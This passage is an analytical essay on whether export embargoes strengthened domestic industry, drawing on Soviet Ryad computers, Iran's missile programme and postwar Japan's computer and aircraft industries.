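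The embargo more plausibly helped bring Moscow's East European allies into the programme. The economist Kazimierz Poznanski, whom Cappiello quotes, argued that Moscow wanted them largely because they could buy Western technology that Soviet industry could not. East Germany had access to IBM technology, and its ES-1040 was the best balanced of the first machines. If Poznanski is right, Moscow had a reason to coordinate because the embargo was looser on Eastern Europe than on the Soviet Union. An equally strict embargo on the whole bloc would have removed that reason.

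The mechanism from the ten-chipmaker example could hardly have worked among ordinary Soviet users. Most Soviet factories and institutes had never been free to buy foreign machines, so the embargo could not redirect their orders. Soviet producers were the ones making incompatible machines, and the state dealt with that by decree.

### What the Unified System left divided

By 1980 Ryad made up essentially all of the bloc's work on general-purpose computers. A second generation, Ryad-2, followed the System/370, again with models assigned to particular countries and plants. OTA considered the programme a significant achievement that had much improved the bloc's ability to produce computers. The bloc's members had therefore truly aligned their architecture and production planning.

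Any unity the embargo produced did not reach the users. The first ES-1020s arrived with faulty programs that a software developer had to rewrite. The operating systems kept IBM's English commands, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. Documentation and maintenance improved slowly. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) still described installation support as poor, repairs as late and feedback from users as inadequate. Soviet factories had customers whether or not they responded to users' needs, so orders gave them little of the feedback that a coordination effect depends on.

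The old divisions between ministries reappeared in minicomputers. The first two models in the Soviet SM series followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's software. The next two followed another American company, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The electronics ministry, which supplied chips to the ministry responsible for the SM series, then decided to make and sell its own replicas of DEC's machines, and the CIA expected a serious conflict between the two. Military computing also became more separate. Lebedev's old institute went on to develop the Elbrus, a powerful multiprocessor with an architecture similar to that of machines from Burroughs, another American firm.

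Soviet organisations also competed for the few Western machines that arrived. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries sent duplicate requests through several intelligence agencies. The winners tended to be organisations with demanding work, such as handling airline reservations or analysing seismic data. They would have been useful critics of Soviet machines, but once they had a Western computer they had less reason to complain about Soviet ones.

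Chips remained the weakest part. The circuits in the first Ryad machines began as copies of a Texas Instruments series, but Soviet factories had trouble making them and altered the design. The ES-1050's circuits ran so hot that some machines reportedly stood idle for long periods after installation. Low output made such problems harder to fix. Firms outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. American manufacturers attributed much of their high yield to volume, which let them quickly find the production steps that were ruining chips.

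### Copying in place of original design

Reverse engineering, or studying a finished product to reproduce it, gave Soviet planners a substitute for the user feedback they lacked. OTA observed that they let the Western market eliminate the technologies that did not work and then adopted those that succeeded. The Ryad computers, for example, used an architecture that IBM's customers had in effect tested at their own expense.

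Copying IBM saved the Soviets some mistakes, but they did not learn what IBM had learned by making them. They and their allies took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. They added no significant improvements, and the CIA thought they had little grasp of why IBM had structured the systems as it had. A country that starts copying a system when it appears, and takes as long as the original developer did, finishes a development cycle behind. To stay compatible, it then has to wait for IBM's next machine before starting its own.

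Through smuggling and espionage, the Soviet Union kept obtaining Western technology to copy. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reprinted a former East European intelligence officer's account of dummy firms in Western Europe that obtained advanced computer and chip technology for the Soviet Union. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, a 1985 CIA file, relayed a count of more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment in Soviet hands. By then the CIA had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor. Many, and probably most, were based on American models, although at least one seemed to be an original design.

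All this weakened the position of anyone who wanted to design something new. Soviet managers had little to gain from taking risks. An engineer with a new design had to persuade them it would work, while an engineer copying an American machine could point to the one already running. Galeev and Sastry argue that CoCom unintentionally taught the Soviets to excel at smuggling and reverse engineering. The embargo very likely made both more important, because it closed off many legal ways to acquire production technology. But technical information, much of it public, helped the Ryad designers more than captured hardware did, and it would have been just as tempting to use without an embargo.

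### How far behind the Soviet Union stayed

OTA compared when similar American and Soviet machines first appeared. The last row of the table comes from the CIA's 1985 assessment.

| American machine | Soviet-bloc counterpart | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural-1 (1955) | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural-4 (1962) | 7 |
| IBM 1620 | Nairi-1 (1964) | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 (1966) | 4 |
| IBM System/360 | Ryad-1 (1972–73) | 6–8 |
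| IBM System/370 | Ryad-2 (late 1970s) | 7–8 |

The table shows that the delay was no shorter after the industry united around one architecture than before. The machines differ too much in purpose to conclude from the table that copying made the delay longer.

First-delivery dates also understate the Soviet lag, because a country can deliver one machine on time and the next thousand late. The CIA added about four years to the gap when it accounted for quantity, quality and performance for the price. In 1979, Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982. By the end of 1981, almost 100,000 of the DEC machines that two of the SM models copied were installed around the world. In a 1986 report, the CIA put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind the American one, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The agency judged that Western export controls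 were only "possibly" a factor in the gap and laid more blame on Soviet production and management.

### How much of the lag was CoCom's doing?

Others give the embargo more credit. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite the leaks. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons co-written by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, cites two other favourable verdicts. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard work on Soviet acquisition of Western technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, said in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was judging his own programme, and his figure covers the whole lead, not just the part the controls produced.

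*Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that controls probably mattered, but argues that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread technology may have mattered most. The CIA's 1985 list of reasons for the computer lag supports this. It omits export controls but includes rigid planning, secrecy, an emphasis on production quotas over quality, factories that could not build what the institutes had designed, and quarrels between ministries. The Japanese memory factory shows how such failings could spoil a legal purchase. The factory, which its builders handed over in Yerevan in December 1976, was rated at 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months because Soviet metals were poor. By then the Japanese firm had stopped making that kind of memory.

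Denial could still have had an effect even though the Soviets absorbed foreign technology poorly. In the same assessment, the CIA expected that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan, which the controls were designed to withhold, would let the Soviets narrow particular gaps at least temporarily. There was some alignment within Soviet computing, but none of these accounts suggests that the embargo left it stronger than it would otherwise have been. They differ on how much the embargo weakened it.

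The Soviet car industry gives a rough idea of what might have happened to Soviet computing without CoCom, because the West did sell the Soviet Union car factories. Fiat coordinated the technology for a huge plant at Tolyatti in the late 1960s. Some 2,500 Western technicians helped to install and start it, and about as many Soviet technicians received training. OTA found that this personal contact did much to help the Soviet side absorb the technology, and car production rose rapidly. But the Soviet side renewed the contract in 1970 and again in 1975, apparently because it had not improved much on what Fiat had supplied. With similar help, the Soviet Union would probably have made more and better computers in the 1970s, but would still have needed Western help with the next model.

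## Did the arms embargo build Iran's missile industry?

Iran lost equipment it already depended on, whereas the Western embargo on the Soviet Union withheld computers that most Soviet users had never had. The missile specialist Michael Elleman writes in *Iran's Missiles* that Iran under the shah had the largest air force in the Gulf, with more than 400 combat aircraft. Most of the aircraft were American, and Iran relied on the West for spare parts, maintenance and pilot training. Western governments cut off much of this support after the 1979 revolution.

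Iran went on to build the largest missile arsenal in the Middle East. The embargo helps explain why its government wanted one so badly, but it explains much less about how Iran got it. North Korea and China sold Iran missiles, production equipment and know-how. And because one state was buying for all its forces, the embargo had few separate buyers to bring together.

### Missiles in place of an air force

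Iraq invaded in 1980 and attacked Iranian cities and oil facilities with Soviet-supplied aircraft and Scud-B ballistic missiles, which could carry a one-ton warhead about 300 kilometres. Iran could barely retaliate because it lacked the technicians and parts to keep its own aircraft flying. New Lines Magazine's *How Iran’s Missile Strategy Has Rewritten the Rules of Middle Eastern Wars* reports that Scuds killed 40 people in the border town of Dezful in February 1984. Tehran said such attacks killed 10,000 to 11,000 civilians during the war.

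Missiles suited a country under an arms embargo because they need no pilots and don't have to be repaired for a second flight. FAS's *Iran*, a profile of the country's arms industry written around 2000, reports that the embargo and the rising price of advanced weapons pushed Iranian factories towards cheaper and simpler arms. In 1985 the government made building a complete missile industry a national goal.

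The same profile attributes the industry's growth mainly to the war, so the embargo's separate effect is hard to judge. The shah had wanted missiles even while he could still buy American aircraft. When Washington refused to sell him its Lance missile, he paid Israel to help develop one, but the project collapsed with the revolution. Iran would probably have built some missiles alongside its air force even without an embargo, but the embargo meant it needed them as a replacement.

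### From Libyan Scuds to solid fuel

Iran's first missile unit belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that the new government kept separate from the regular army. A young engineer, Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, led it. According to New Lines Magazine, whose account draws partly on memoirs, Syria trained Moghaddam's team of 13 but would not let them take any missiles home. Libya then supplied 30 Scuds with its own crews, who excluded the Iranians from the technical work and launched the first missiles in March 1985. North Korea agreed to provide 100 copies of the Scud-B and help build a factory in Iran.

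Iran International, a London-based Iranian broadcaster, reports that Iran bought a smaller number of missiles from North Korea, 30 in February 1986, after lending Pyongyang the money to produce them, and later bought whole production lines. In either version, Iran found a seller outside the embargo that would supply both the weapon and the means of making it. The Soviet Union had looked for such a seller in computing and mostly failed.

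| Missiles and range | What Iran imported | What Iran did itself | Evidence for Iran's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahab-1 and Shahab-2, 300–500 km | North Korean missiles, production lines and specialists | Assembled missiles and made an unknown share of the parts | Official statements and outside estimates |
| Shahab-3 and Ghadr, 1,000–1,600 km | North Korean Nodong missiles | Fitted a lighter airframe and longer fuel tanks | Flight tests |
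| Sajjil, 2,000 km | Chinese equipment and know-how for smaller rockets | Developed larger motors and a two-stage missile | Flight tests from 2008 to 2011 |
| Fateh-110 and Zolfaghar, 200–700 km | The same Chinese technology and, by Iran International's account, a Chinese missile to build on | Added guidance and steering fins to an artillery rocket, then enlarged it | Satellite images of craters, and use in combat |

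The evidence is weakest for the Scud copies. North Korean specialists worked in Iran to teach the basic steps of production, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Program*, and in 1993 the defence minister announced that Iran could make such missiles itself. But in *Iran's Missile Priorities after the Nuclear Deal*, Elleman wrote that analysts still disputed whether Iran could make the liquid-fuel engines, and that the evidence pointed to Iran importing them.

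This dependence gave Iran a reason to turn to solid fuel. In a solid-fuel motor, the propellant sets into a firm block inside the casing, so the motor does not need the pumps and plumbing of a liquid-fuel engine. Crews can also launch the missile within minutes instead of hours. In the 1990s and 2000s Iran bought Chinese equipment and know-how for making solid-fuel artillery rockets, and its engineers used what they learned to build much larger motors. This step supports the idea that denial strengthens the target better than any other in the programme. Iran could not count on getting engines from abroad, so it developed a type of missile that was also better for fighting, although the first factories for it came from China.

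Accuracy took longer. Iran developed the Fateh-110 from the unguided Zelzal rocket, which missed by more than three kilometres half the time. Judging by craters from a 2012 exercise, half of the Fateh-110s still landed more than 800 to 1,100 metres from their target. When Iran fired seven of the related Zolfaghar missiles at Islamic State in Syria in June 2017, only two landed in the suspected target area. Elleman expected Iran to need many more years and scores of flight tests before it could reliably hit a particular building or bunker. But in January 2020, most of the Zolfaghars it fired at the Ayn al-Asad air base in Iraq struck key targets.

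### One state customer and two military industries

Iran's missile makers had one customer, the state, but belonged to more than one organisation. In 1981 the government put its military factories under a new body in the Defence Ministry, and in 1983 it allowed the Guards to set up their own industries. It merged the Defence Ministry with the Guards' ministry in 1989, according to NTI, an American group that works on weapons proliferation. The merged ministry's Aerospace Industries Organisation now oversees missile production, with one group of factories for liquid-fuel missiles and another for solid-fuel ones.

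The Guards continued their own development work after the merger. Around the same time, they created a research body, the Self-Sufficiency Jihad Organisation, and some of the Guards who had worked on missiles at the ministry moved there, Iran International reports. The ministry made the Scud copies while Moghaddam's group pursued its own projects. The division has since become less clear. Alhurra's *Iran’s Missile Propaganda…Myth Fact-Checked* describes the Aerospace Industries Organisation as formally part of the ministry but in practice integrated with the Guards.

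These bodies have a wide network of suppliers. The American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* reports that more than 3,150 firms and 92 universities work with the ministry. Some of the university research is very practical. For example, staff at the ministry's own Malek Ashtar University have published a model of how long the binder in solid rocket fuel takes to harden.

This is alignment, since the state, its factories and its universities have committed to one another for decades. But there is little sign that denial produced it by solving a coordination problem. In the example, each of the ten chipmakers held back because its competitors could keep buying the better foreign machine. No Iranian missile unit had a competitor like that. The same government decided what to import and what to make, and it could pay for both. When North Korea's missiles were better than Iran's, the government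 bought them along with the production lines. The embargo changed what the government spent its money on. The merger of 1989 came a decade after the embargo began and, like the Soviet computer order of 1967, was a government decision.

The Guards also gave their engineers honest feedback, which Soviet computer designers rarely got from their users. The Guards both fire the missiles and help develop them, so they have good reason to report a miss. They have also had many chances to see the missiles used, in their own strikes and, according to New Lines Magazine, in their allies' wars in Gaza and Yemen.

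The duplication between the Guards and the regular forces never went away. In February 2025, after 46 years of embargo, a deputy commander of the regular army boasted that its ground force and its air defence force made their own weapons, The Jerusalem Post reported. Drone production is also divided. State corporations under the ministry make the Ababil and Mohajer, while the Guards' ground force developed the Meraj and their aerospace force has its own manufacturer, Shahed, according to Iran Watch's *The Private Companies Propelling Iran’s Drone Industry*. Some of this may be rivalry, but separate factories are weak evidence of it because they are also useful to a country that expects air raids. According to leaked company documents, every Iranian drone plant has two replacement sites.

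### The same embargo and a weak air force

Iran's aircraft industry did far worse than its missile industry, though it faced the same embargo, had the same customer and could appeal to the same national goal of self-sufficiency. By the mid-1980s Iranian factories could make some aircraft parts and assemble fighters. Iranian officials later made large claims about spare parts, including that the army's aviation wing would produce 90 per cent of what it needed in 1997. Yet around 2000 FAS still called the air and air defence forces the weakest part of the country's defences. Most of the replacements for Iran's ageing American fighters came from Russia and China, and the home-built aircraft FAS lists are trainers.

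The air-power analyst Justin Bronk said in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2025) that in June 2025 Israel could send fighters and even drones into Iranian airspace every day. He was describing the collapse of Iran's ground-based air defences, but Iran's fighters did not keep the Israelis out either.

Much of the difference is that missiles are easier to build than fighters. A rocket motor has to work once, for a minute or two, while a fighter's engine has to run for hundreds of hours at temperatures that destroy ordinary metals. A missile that misses by a kilometre can still frighten a city, but a fighter that isn't quite fit for combat is of little use. Iran could buy complete aircraft from Russia and China, but it found no equivalent of North Korea's Scud factory for modern fighters. Missiles also took money that might have gone to aircraft, because Iran saw them as a cheap way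 to offset its neighbours' stronger air forces.

The embargo clearly weakened Iran during the war with Iraq, and for a long time afterwards its missiles were a poor substitute for aircraft. Elleman put the chance that a single Shahab-1 would destroy even a soft target, such as an exposed aircraft, at between one in 100 and one in 1,000. One fired at a city would probably kill fewer than five people. The argument that the embargo backfired is stronger from 2020, when Iran could hit its targets. Between February and May 2026 it launched more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates alone, according to CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*. If Iran had spent its money on Western aircraft instead, it might have been less able to do that, since aircraft on runways are easier to destroy than missiles in tunnels. But Iran went four decades without a modern air force,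 and for most of that time it had no accurate missiles either.

### What Iran still buys abroad

American court cases and sanctions notices show in fair detail what Iran cannot yet make, or cannot make well enough. Croucher (2026) collects them in *How Iran can still build missiles*, written for *Newsweek*. Prosecutors charged a Chinese national with supplying a special graphite for missile nose tips between 2019 and 2022, and four others with sending American electronics to Iran through front companies from 2007 to 2020. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Beijing front that supplied accelerometers and gyroscopes, the sensors a missile uses to track its own movement. A year later it blocked a ship carrying a machine for making gyroscopes, which Iran evidently wanted so that it could make them itself instead of importing them.

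Iran depends most on imported chemicals. Solid rocket fuel needs an oxidiser, which Iran makes from sodium perchlorate, and much of that comes from China. The Treasury says another network has obtained hundreds of tonnes of propellant ingredients for Iran since 2023.

Machine tools pose a similar problem. CSIS finds that Chinese ones are mostly good enough for Iran, but the controllers that turn instructions into precise movements come mainly from Japan's Fanuc and Germany's Siemens. Even the few Iranian toolmakers advertise that they use these controllers. Iranian buyers put several companies between the manufacturer and the missile factory to hide where such goods are going, often using separate firms to order, pay for, ship and receive them.

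After decades of embargo, Iran's missile makers still lack a complete supply chain at home. Some of their reliance on imports may be a choice, since Iran has little reason to build a plant for a chemical that China will sell. But this reliance leaves Iran exposed if those sales stop.

### Did the Missile Technology Control Regime slow Iran down?

The G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is an understanding among exporting states, not a treaty. Members agree to refuse almost all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the plants that make them. They also license sales of related parts, materials and equipment.

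The Missile Technology Control Regime came too late to stop Iran from getting its first Scuds, and neither of the main sellers, North Korea and China, joined it, though China promised to observe some of its guidelines. Iran could also build missiles that stayed under the regime's 300-kilometre threshold. The Zelzal-2 rocket carries 600 kilograms for 200 kilometres, and the first Fateh-110 carried 450 kilograms about as far. Iran used the skills it gained from making them to build the Zolfaghar, which flies about 700 kilometres.

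The UN Security Council added its own restrictions in 2010. It expanded an arms embargo on Iran, as the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) records, and banned launches of certain ballistic missiles. Four years later the UN Panel of Experts (2014), which monitored the sanctions, reported several launches that breached the ban and a new launch site near Shahrud. According to Charbonneau's *U.N. Experts' Report Shows Iran's Deceptive Procurement Tactics* (2014), the panel thought Iran's illicit buying might have slowed but could not tell whether Iran was buying less or hiding it better.

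Controls probably did slow the programme. Elleman expected them to "slow, but not stop progress". Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, conclude much the same about efforts since the Cold War to deny technology to determined states, and add that these efforts also spurred domestic development. Neither study estimates how many years Iran was delayed. Iran's long trouble with liquid-fuel engines is consistent with its having been held back by a lack of sellers, but the Sajjil's slow development may have had purely technical causes.

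### What the wars of 2025 and 2026 revealed

Before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, an American intelligence official put Iran's production at 50 ballistic missiles a month, while Israeli intelligence projected about 240. Parkin, in *Always Be Casting*, tried to explain the gap by counting the underground pits in which Iran casts solid-fuel motors. Workers pour the fuel into a motor in the pit and leave it there to harden, which takes longer than any other step. If 44 pits each hold one motor for ten days, Iran can make about 136 motors in a 31-day month. With more pits and faster hardening, Parkin's estimate rises to 217.

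The Israeli figure was therefore plausible as an estimate of Iran's capacity once new pits at Shahroud were in use. Parkin calculated a capacity of 62 to 95 a month for the older pits alone. Because even that range is above the American figure of 50, Parkin concluded that the Americans were estimating actual output, which a shortage of ingredients may have limited.

Israel's strikes in June 2025 concentrated on the fuel-mixing machines and left most of Shahroud's pits alone. Within about eight months, Iran appears to have more than replaced the roughly 200 launchers it had lost, The Jerusalem Post reported. This recovery depended on foreign supply. After the Israeli strikes of October 2024 and again after those of June 2025, China sent enough sodium perchlorate for hundreds of missiles, according to *Holding China Accountable for Iran* (2026) by JINSA, a Washington group that favours close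 security ties with Israel.

The American and Israeli campaign of February to April 2026 did far more damage. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites among the targets of strikes since 2024. Israel and the United States also bombed universities that helped with missile design and plants that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium. The attackers targeted the domestic network Iran had built under the embargo.

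Estimates of how many missiles Iran has left differ. American assessments cited by CSIS found that 70 per cent of the pre-war stock had survived by June, while the Middle East Institute reports intelligence estimates that the stock had roughly halved. In November American officials put the number of ballistic missiles at 1,500 to 2,500, with low confidence. Croucher reports that, according to a Western official, Iran was making up to 50 a month, about half its pre-war rate, although the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared in April that it could no longer build any.

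Those 50 missiles may contain little that Iran has made since the war. Lamson thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from finished parts it had stockpiled, without repairing the factories that made the parts. It would need those factories to improve its missiles or design new ones. Until the old parts run out, outsiders will struggle to judge from the monthly total how much of the industry has survived.

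## What aligned Japanese industry after the war?

Unlike the Soviet Union or Iran, Japan after 1945 was an American ally, and it imported nearly all the technology for its fast-growing industries, mostly from the United States. It also belonged to CoCom, so it helped enforce the embargo on the Soviet bloc. Its history is mainly useful for finding out whether buyers and suppliers can align without being cut off from foreign technology.

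American computers started arriving in Japan in 1954, and the Japanese government limited their sale. IBM refused for several years to license its basic patents to Japanese manufacturers, but that was one company protecting its business, and it gave way in 1960. The Japanese computer industry is therefore a poor example of an industry that grew because foreigners withheld technology. Foreign governments withheld technology from Japan mainly in aerospace. The Allied occupation banned all aircraft work until 1952, and the US government later held back parts of its rocket and fighter technology.

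### Patents in exchange for a market

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent little on computers at first. In 1955 it set up a committee of officials, scientists and manufacturers to consider the future of computers, with $2,200 to spend in its first year. The committee recommended encouraging domestic production, acquiring foreign technology and limiting imports, according to Julian Gresser's 1980 study for the U.S. Congress. Direct subsidies to computer makers totaled only about $1 million between 1957 and 1961.

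Control of the market mattered more than the money. By 1960 imports made up 70 per cent of the Japanese digital computer market. The government raised the basic tariff from 15 to 25 per cent and favoured Japanese machines in its own purchases. It also tightened the allocation of foreign exchange for imported computers. A company that wanted an American machine needed dollars to pay for it, so officials could stop the purchase without banning the product.

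Foreign exchange rules also gave MITI leverage over IBM, whose Japanese subsidiary could not send royalties to its parent without government approval. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020) reports that the government withheld unconditional approval while IBM did not license its patents. In October 1960 MITI accepted IBM's terms for operating in Japan, and IBM agreed to license the patents. Within weeks eight manufacturers initialled five-year agreements, with royalties of 5 per cent on machines and 1 per cent on components.

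Texas Instruments later struck a similar bargain over integrated circuits. It was allowed to manufacture in Japan through a joint venture with Sony, and in return it reportedly agreed to license its patents to five Japanese companies and limit its output to at most a tenth of the market. MITI could offer both American companies entry to the whole market, far more than any single Japanese manufacturer could, and neither company could bypass MITI by making a separate deal with one manufacturer.

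### Renting out domestic computers

Foreign companies rented out their computers for between a fortieth and a sixtieth of the purchase price each month. A Japanese manufacturer that did the same would have waited years to recover the cost of building each machine. In August 1961, the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) began buying computers from seven Japanese manufacturers and renting them to users, so JECC waited for the rental income instead of the manufacturers.

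According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC)* (2020), a user could return a rented computer at three months' notice after the first year, and the manufacturer had to take it back at its remaining book value. Anchordoguy's *Mastering the market* (1988) puts the monthly fee at one forty-fourth of the computer's price, so a machine had to stay rented for nearly four years to earn back its price. JECC would not finance machines with more than about a quarter foreign parts.

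Users therefore risked little by trying a domestic computer, and manufacturers lost money when users returned machines early. Soviet computer factories did not have customers who could return a machine if they changed their minds.

MITI arrived at this arrangement in stages. 宮﨑 (Miyazaki, 2020), in *JECC(日本電子計算機株式会社)の設立過程*, a history of the company's founding, describes four successive proposals. The first was a joint venture with an American partner, and the second was a company that would have handled research, production and sales for the whole industry. The idea of a rental agency gained favor after a survey found that most potential users wanted to rent. The manufacturers professed support throughout, but worked to keep their freedom to sell as they liked. According to the museum, the government put up half of JECC's capital, but in Miyazaki's more detailed account the seven manufacturers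 were the only investors. Either way, the state supplied a great deal of credit, with Japan Development Bank lending to JECC totaling about ¥350 billion for fiscal years 1971 to 1979, counting the amount MITI requested for 1979.

Some buyers had their own reasons to choose Japanese machines. Government offices used about a quarter of all domestic computers in the 1960s. The large manufacturers also belonged to corporate groups, or *keiretsu*, whose members owned shares in one another and borrowed from the same bank. Dai-ichi Bank, for example, replaced its IBM online banking system with one from Fujitsu, a company in its circle. Unlike an ordinary customer, a bank that lends to a computer maker shares in the benefit when the maker's next machine is better. In chips, the manufacturers developed products jointly with makers of calculators and communications equipment. *Interfirm Cooperation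 in Japan's Integrated Circuit Industry, 1960s–1970s* (2013), which draws on interviews at NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu, attributes much of the industry's strength to this joint work.

### Pairing rivals before the market opened

MITI had more trouble getting the manufacturers to work with one another. In 1966 Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu set up a joint software company, which the ministry hoped would write one operating system for all their computers. According to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Software (joint investment by NEC, Hitachi, and Fujitsu)*, the three manufacturers could not agree, so the ministry divided the work.

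In April 1971, under American pressure, the Japanese government decided to open the computer market in stages by the end of 1975. MITI thought the country's six computer makers could not survive the opening, because they made similar machines for a market much smaller than the American one. It offered development grants to companies that formed alliances, and by November all six had paired off: Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki. The three pairs received about ¥57 billion between 1972 and 1976, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers*.

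Fujitsu and Hitachi agreed to divide the M series, a range of compatible computers, taking two models each. Then Fujitsu announced a model that competed with one of Hitachi's, and Hitachi retaliated with two more. NEC and Toshiba did better and produced a joint series called ACOS. Oki left its partnership in 1975 and turned to terminals and other peripheral equipment.

Even so, the industry took most of its home market. Fujitsu overtook IBM there in 1979, when IBM's share had dropped to 27 per cent, according to U.S. House of Representatives' *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989), a polemic against Japanese business methods. It puts IBM's share at 43 per cent in Britain and at least half in every other non-communist country. If these figures are roughly right, protection and JECC made a large difference, whether or not the manufacturers worked in harmony.

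Fujitsu also had foreign help. It owned about 30 per cent of Amdahl, a Californian company whose founder had worked for IBM, and manufactured a mainframe for it, Time's *Pacific Overtures* reported. An American insurer bought one of the machines for $5.5 million, $1.3 million less than the equivalent IBM model. Through Amdahl, Fujitsu had access to an American designer and to American customers who were under no pressure to buy Japanese.

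### The VLSI project

In 1975 the Japanese manufacturers expected IBM to release a new generation of computers by 1980 at the latest, using very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, which pack far more components onto a chip. Leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for a single national effort to match IBM's new machines. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, found that the companies all opposed the plan at first and that MITI doubted it would work. The companies wanted subsidies without interference, but joined because they could not get the subsidies any other way.

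The VLSI Technology Research Association ran from 1976 to 1980. Its members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. They spent about ¥70 billion ($288 million), of which ¥30 billion came from the government as interest-free loans. A history by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts the total at ¥110 billion, but Gresser's study supports the lower figure.

Most joint projects in Japan let each company work in its own laboratory. The association instead brought about 100 researchers together in a wing of NEC's research centre, after its members had argued for half a year about the location. Each of the six teams had one leader and drew its researchers from several organisations. Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official, ran the association and joined IBM's Japanese subsidiary when the project ended. He said he spent the four years drinking with the researchers as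 often as he could, to hear their complaints and get them talking to one another.

Three of the teams worked on the machines that draw circuit patterns. About fifty other companies, including Canon and Olympus, helped the laboratory build experimental equipment. Five large chipmakers were deciding together what tools they would need and helping to develop them, as a Chinese maker of etching machines would want its customers to do. By 1980 the association had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines of a micrometre or less. Over the same years, the foreign share of the Japanese market for chipmaking tools fell from between 70 and 80 per cent to about 50 per cent.

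American toolmakers were still free to sell to Japan while this happened. Sakakibara cites an estimate that the association spent a quarter to a third of its money in the United States, on the most advanced manufacturing and test equipment it could find. Japanese chipmakers and toolmakers aligned while their researchers used the foreign machines they hoped to replace.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that firms need to be cut off before they will cooperate. In both cases, the companies were preparing for more foreign competition. MITI paired the computer makers because the market was going to open, and the politicians pushed for the VLSI project because IBM was about to become a more dangerous competitor.

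### How much the firms cooperated

The association applied for more than 1,000 patents. Researchers from different companies collaborated on only 16 per cent of the inventions, and more than half the applications named a single applicant. Yasuo Tarui, who managed the joint laboratory, admitted that 16 per cent might look low but thought it showed real interaction. The figure is high for the industry. Samuels (1987), in *Research Collaboration in Japan*, reports that 2.8 per cent of patent applications in electronics and communications were joint in 1982, although a shared application is not quite the same as a shared invention.

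Samuels is more sceptical about Japanese cooperation in general. Members of government projects usually divided the work finely and did it at their own companies, and competitors seldom sustained an alliance without public sponsorship. One participant in the VLSI project said that "the weakest gained the most", which suggests that the project did more to spread knowledge among the five companies than to create it. Callon (1995) goes further in *Divided Sun*, a study of four MITI projects that began in or after 1975. In a passage quoted in MIT Technology Review, he calls the cooperative structures of such consortia "often nothing but a public show" that hid fierce competition.

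The Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* credits the VLSI programme with Japan's lead in memory chips in the 1980s. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, accepts that the programme helped but explains why cooperation was unusually easy in this case. In those years a chipmaker's productivity in memory depended heavily on the machine that printed the circuit pattern. The five companies could develop better printing machines together without discussing how each fitted its other production steps around them, and then compete on the chips.

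By the late 1990s that separation had broken down, because the choice of new materials and the design of the transistor depended on each other. Japan still set up a series of consortia on the VLSI model. Two of them, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building, but their researchers learned of each other's results at open seminars and society meetings and ended up doing much the same research. An engineer at Selete told Fujimura that the leading companies were ahead of the consortium and would use its processes only if their own failed.

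The sceptics and the admirers are partly describing different things. For four years, with a subsidy and facing a known rival, the five companies cooperated on tools that all of them would buy, but very little on anything they sold.

### Aircraft engineers in cars and railways

The occupation authorities went much further than export controls. They banned civil and military aviation along with all aircraft research, development and manufacture, as The Japan Times' *Up up and away* (2007) describes. The institutes that had designed wartime aircraft closed, and their engineers lost their jobs.

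Many of them went into the car industry, which was still small. The Japan Times' *Carmakers owe success to warplanes* (2005) credits them with bringing technologies that helped Japanese carmakers meet the later boom in demand. Others joined the national railways' research institute and worked on what became the Shinkansen, the high-speed line that opened in 1964. *Cross-Disciplinary Technology Transfer in Trans-World War II Japan* traces how former aeronautical engineers developed the train's wheeled undercarriage.

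Both industries found customers, but the ban helped them by releasing skilled people, not by solving a coordination problem among buyers. The ban did not unite even the railway's own staff. The Deutsches Institut für Japanstudien describes a series of "revolts" by the aircraft designers against railway headquarters. It is also hard to tell how much the ban contributed, since a defeated Japan would have ordered few warplanes anyway.

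The ban kept the aircraft industry from designing or building aircraft for seven years. The industry restarted in 1952 by repairing American military aircraft and then built four generations of American fighters under licence, from the F-86 to the F-15, according to Japan Aerospace's *The history of aerospace in Japan*. So it recovered because the United States, which had imposed the ban, began supplying it with work and designs.

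### The H-II rocket

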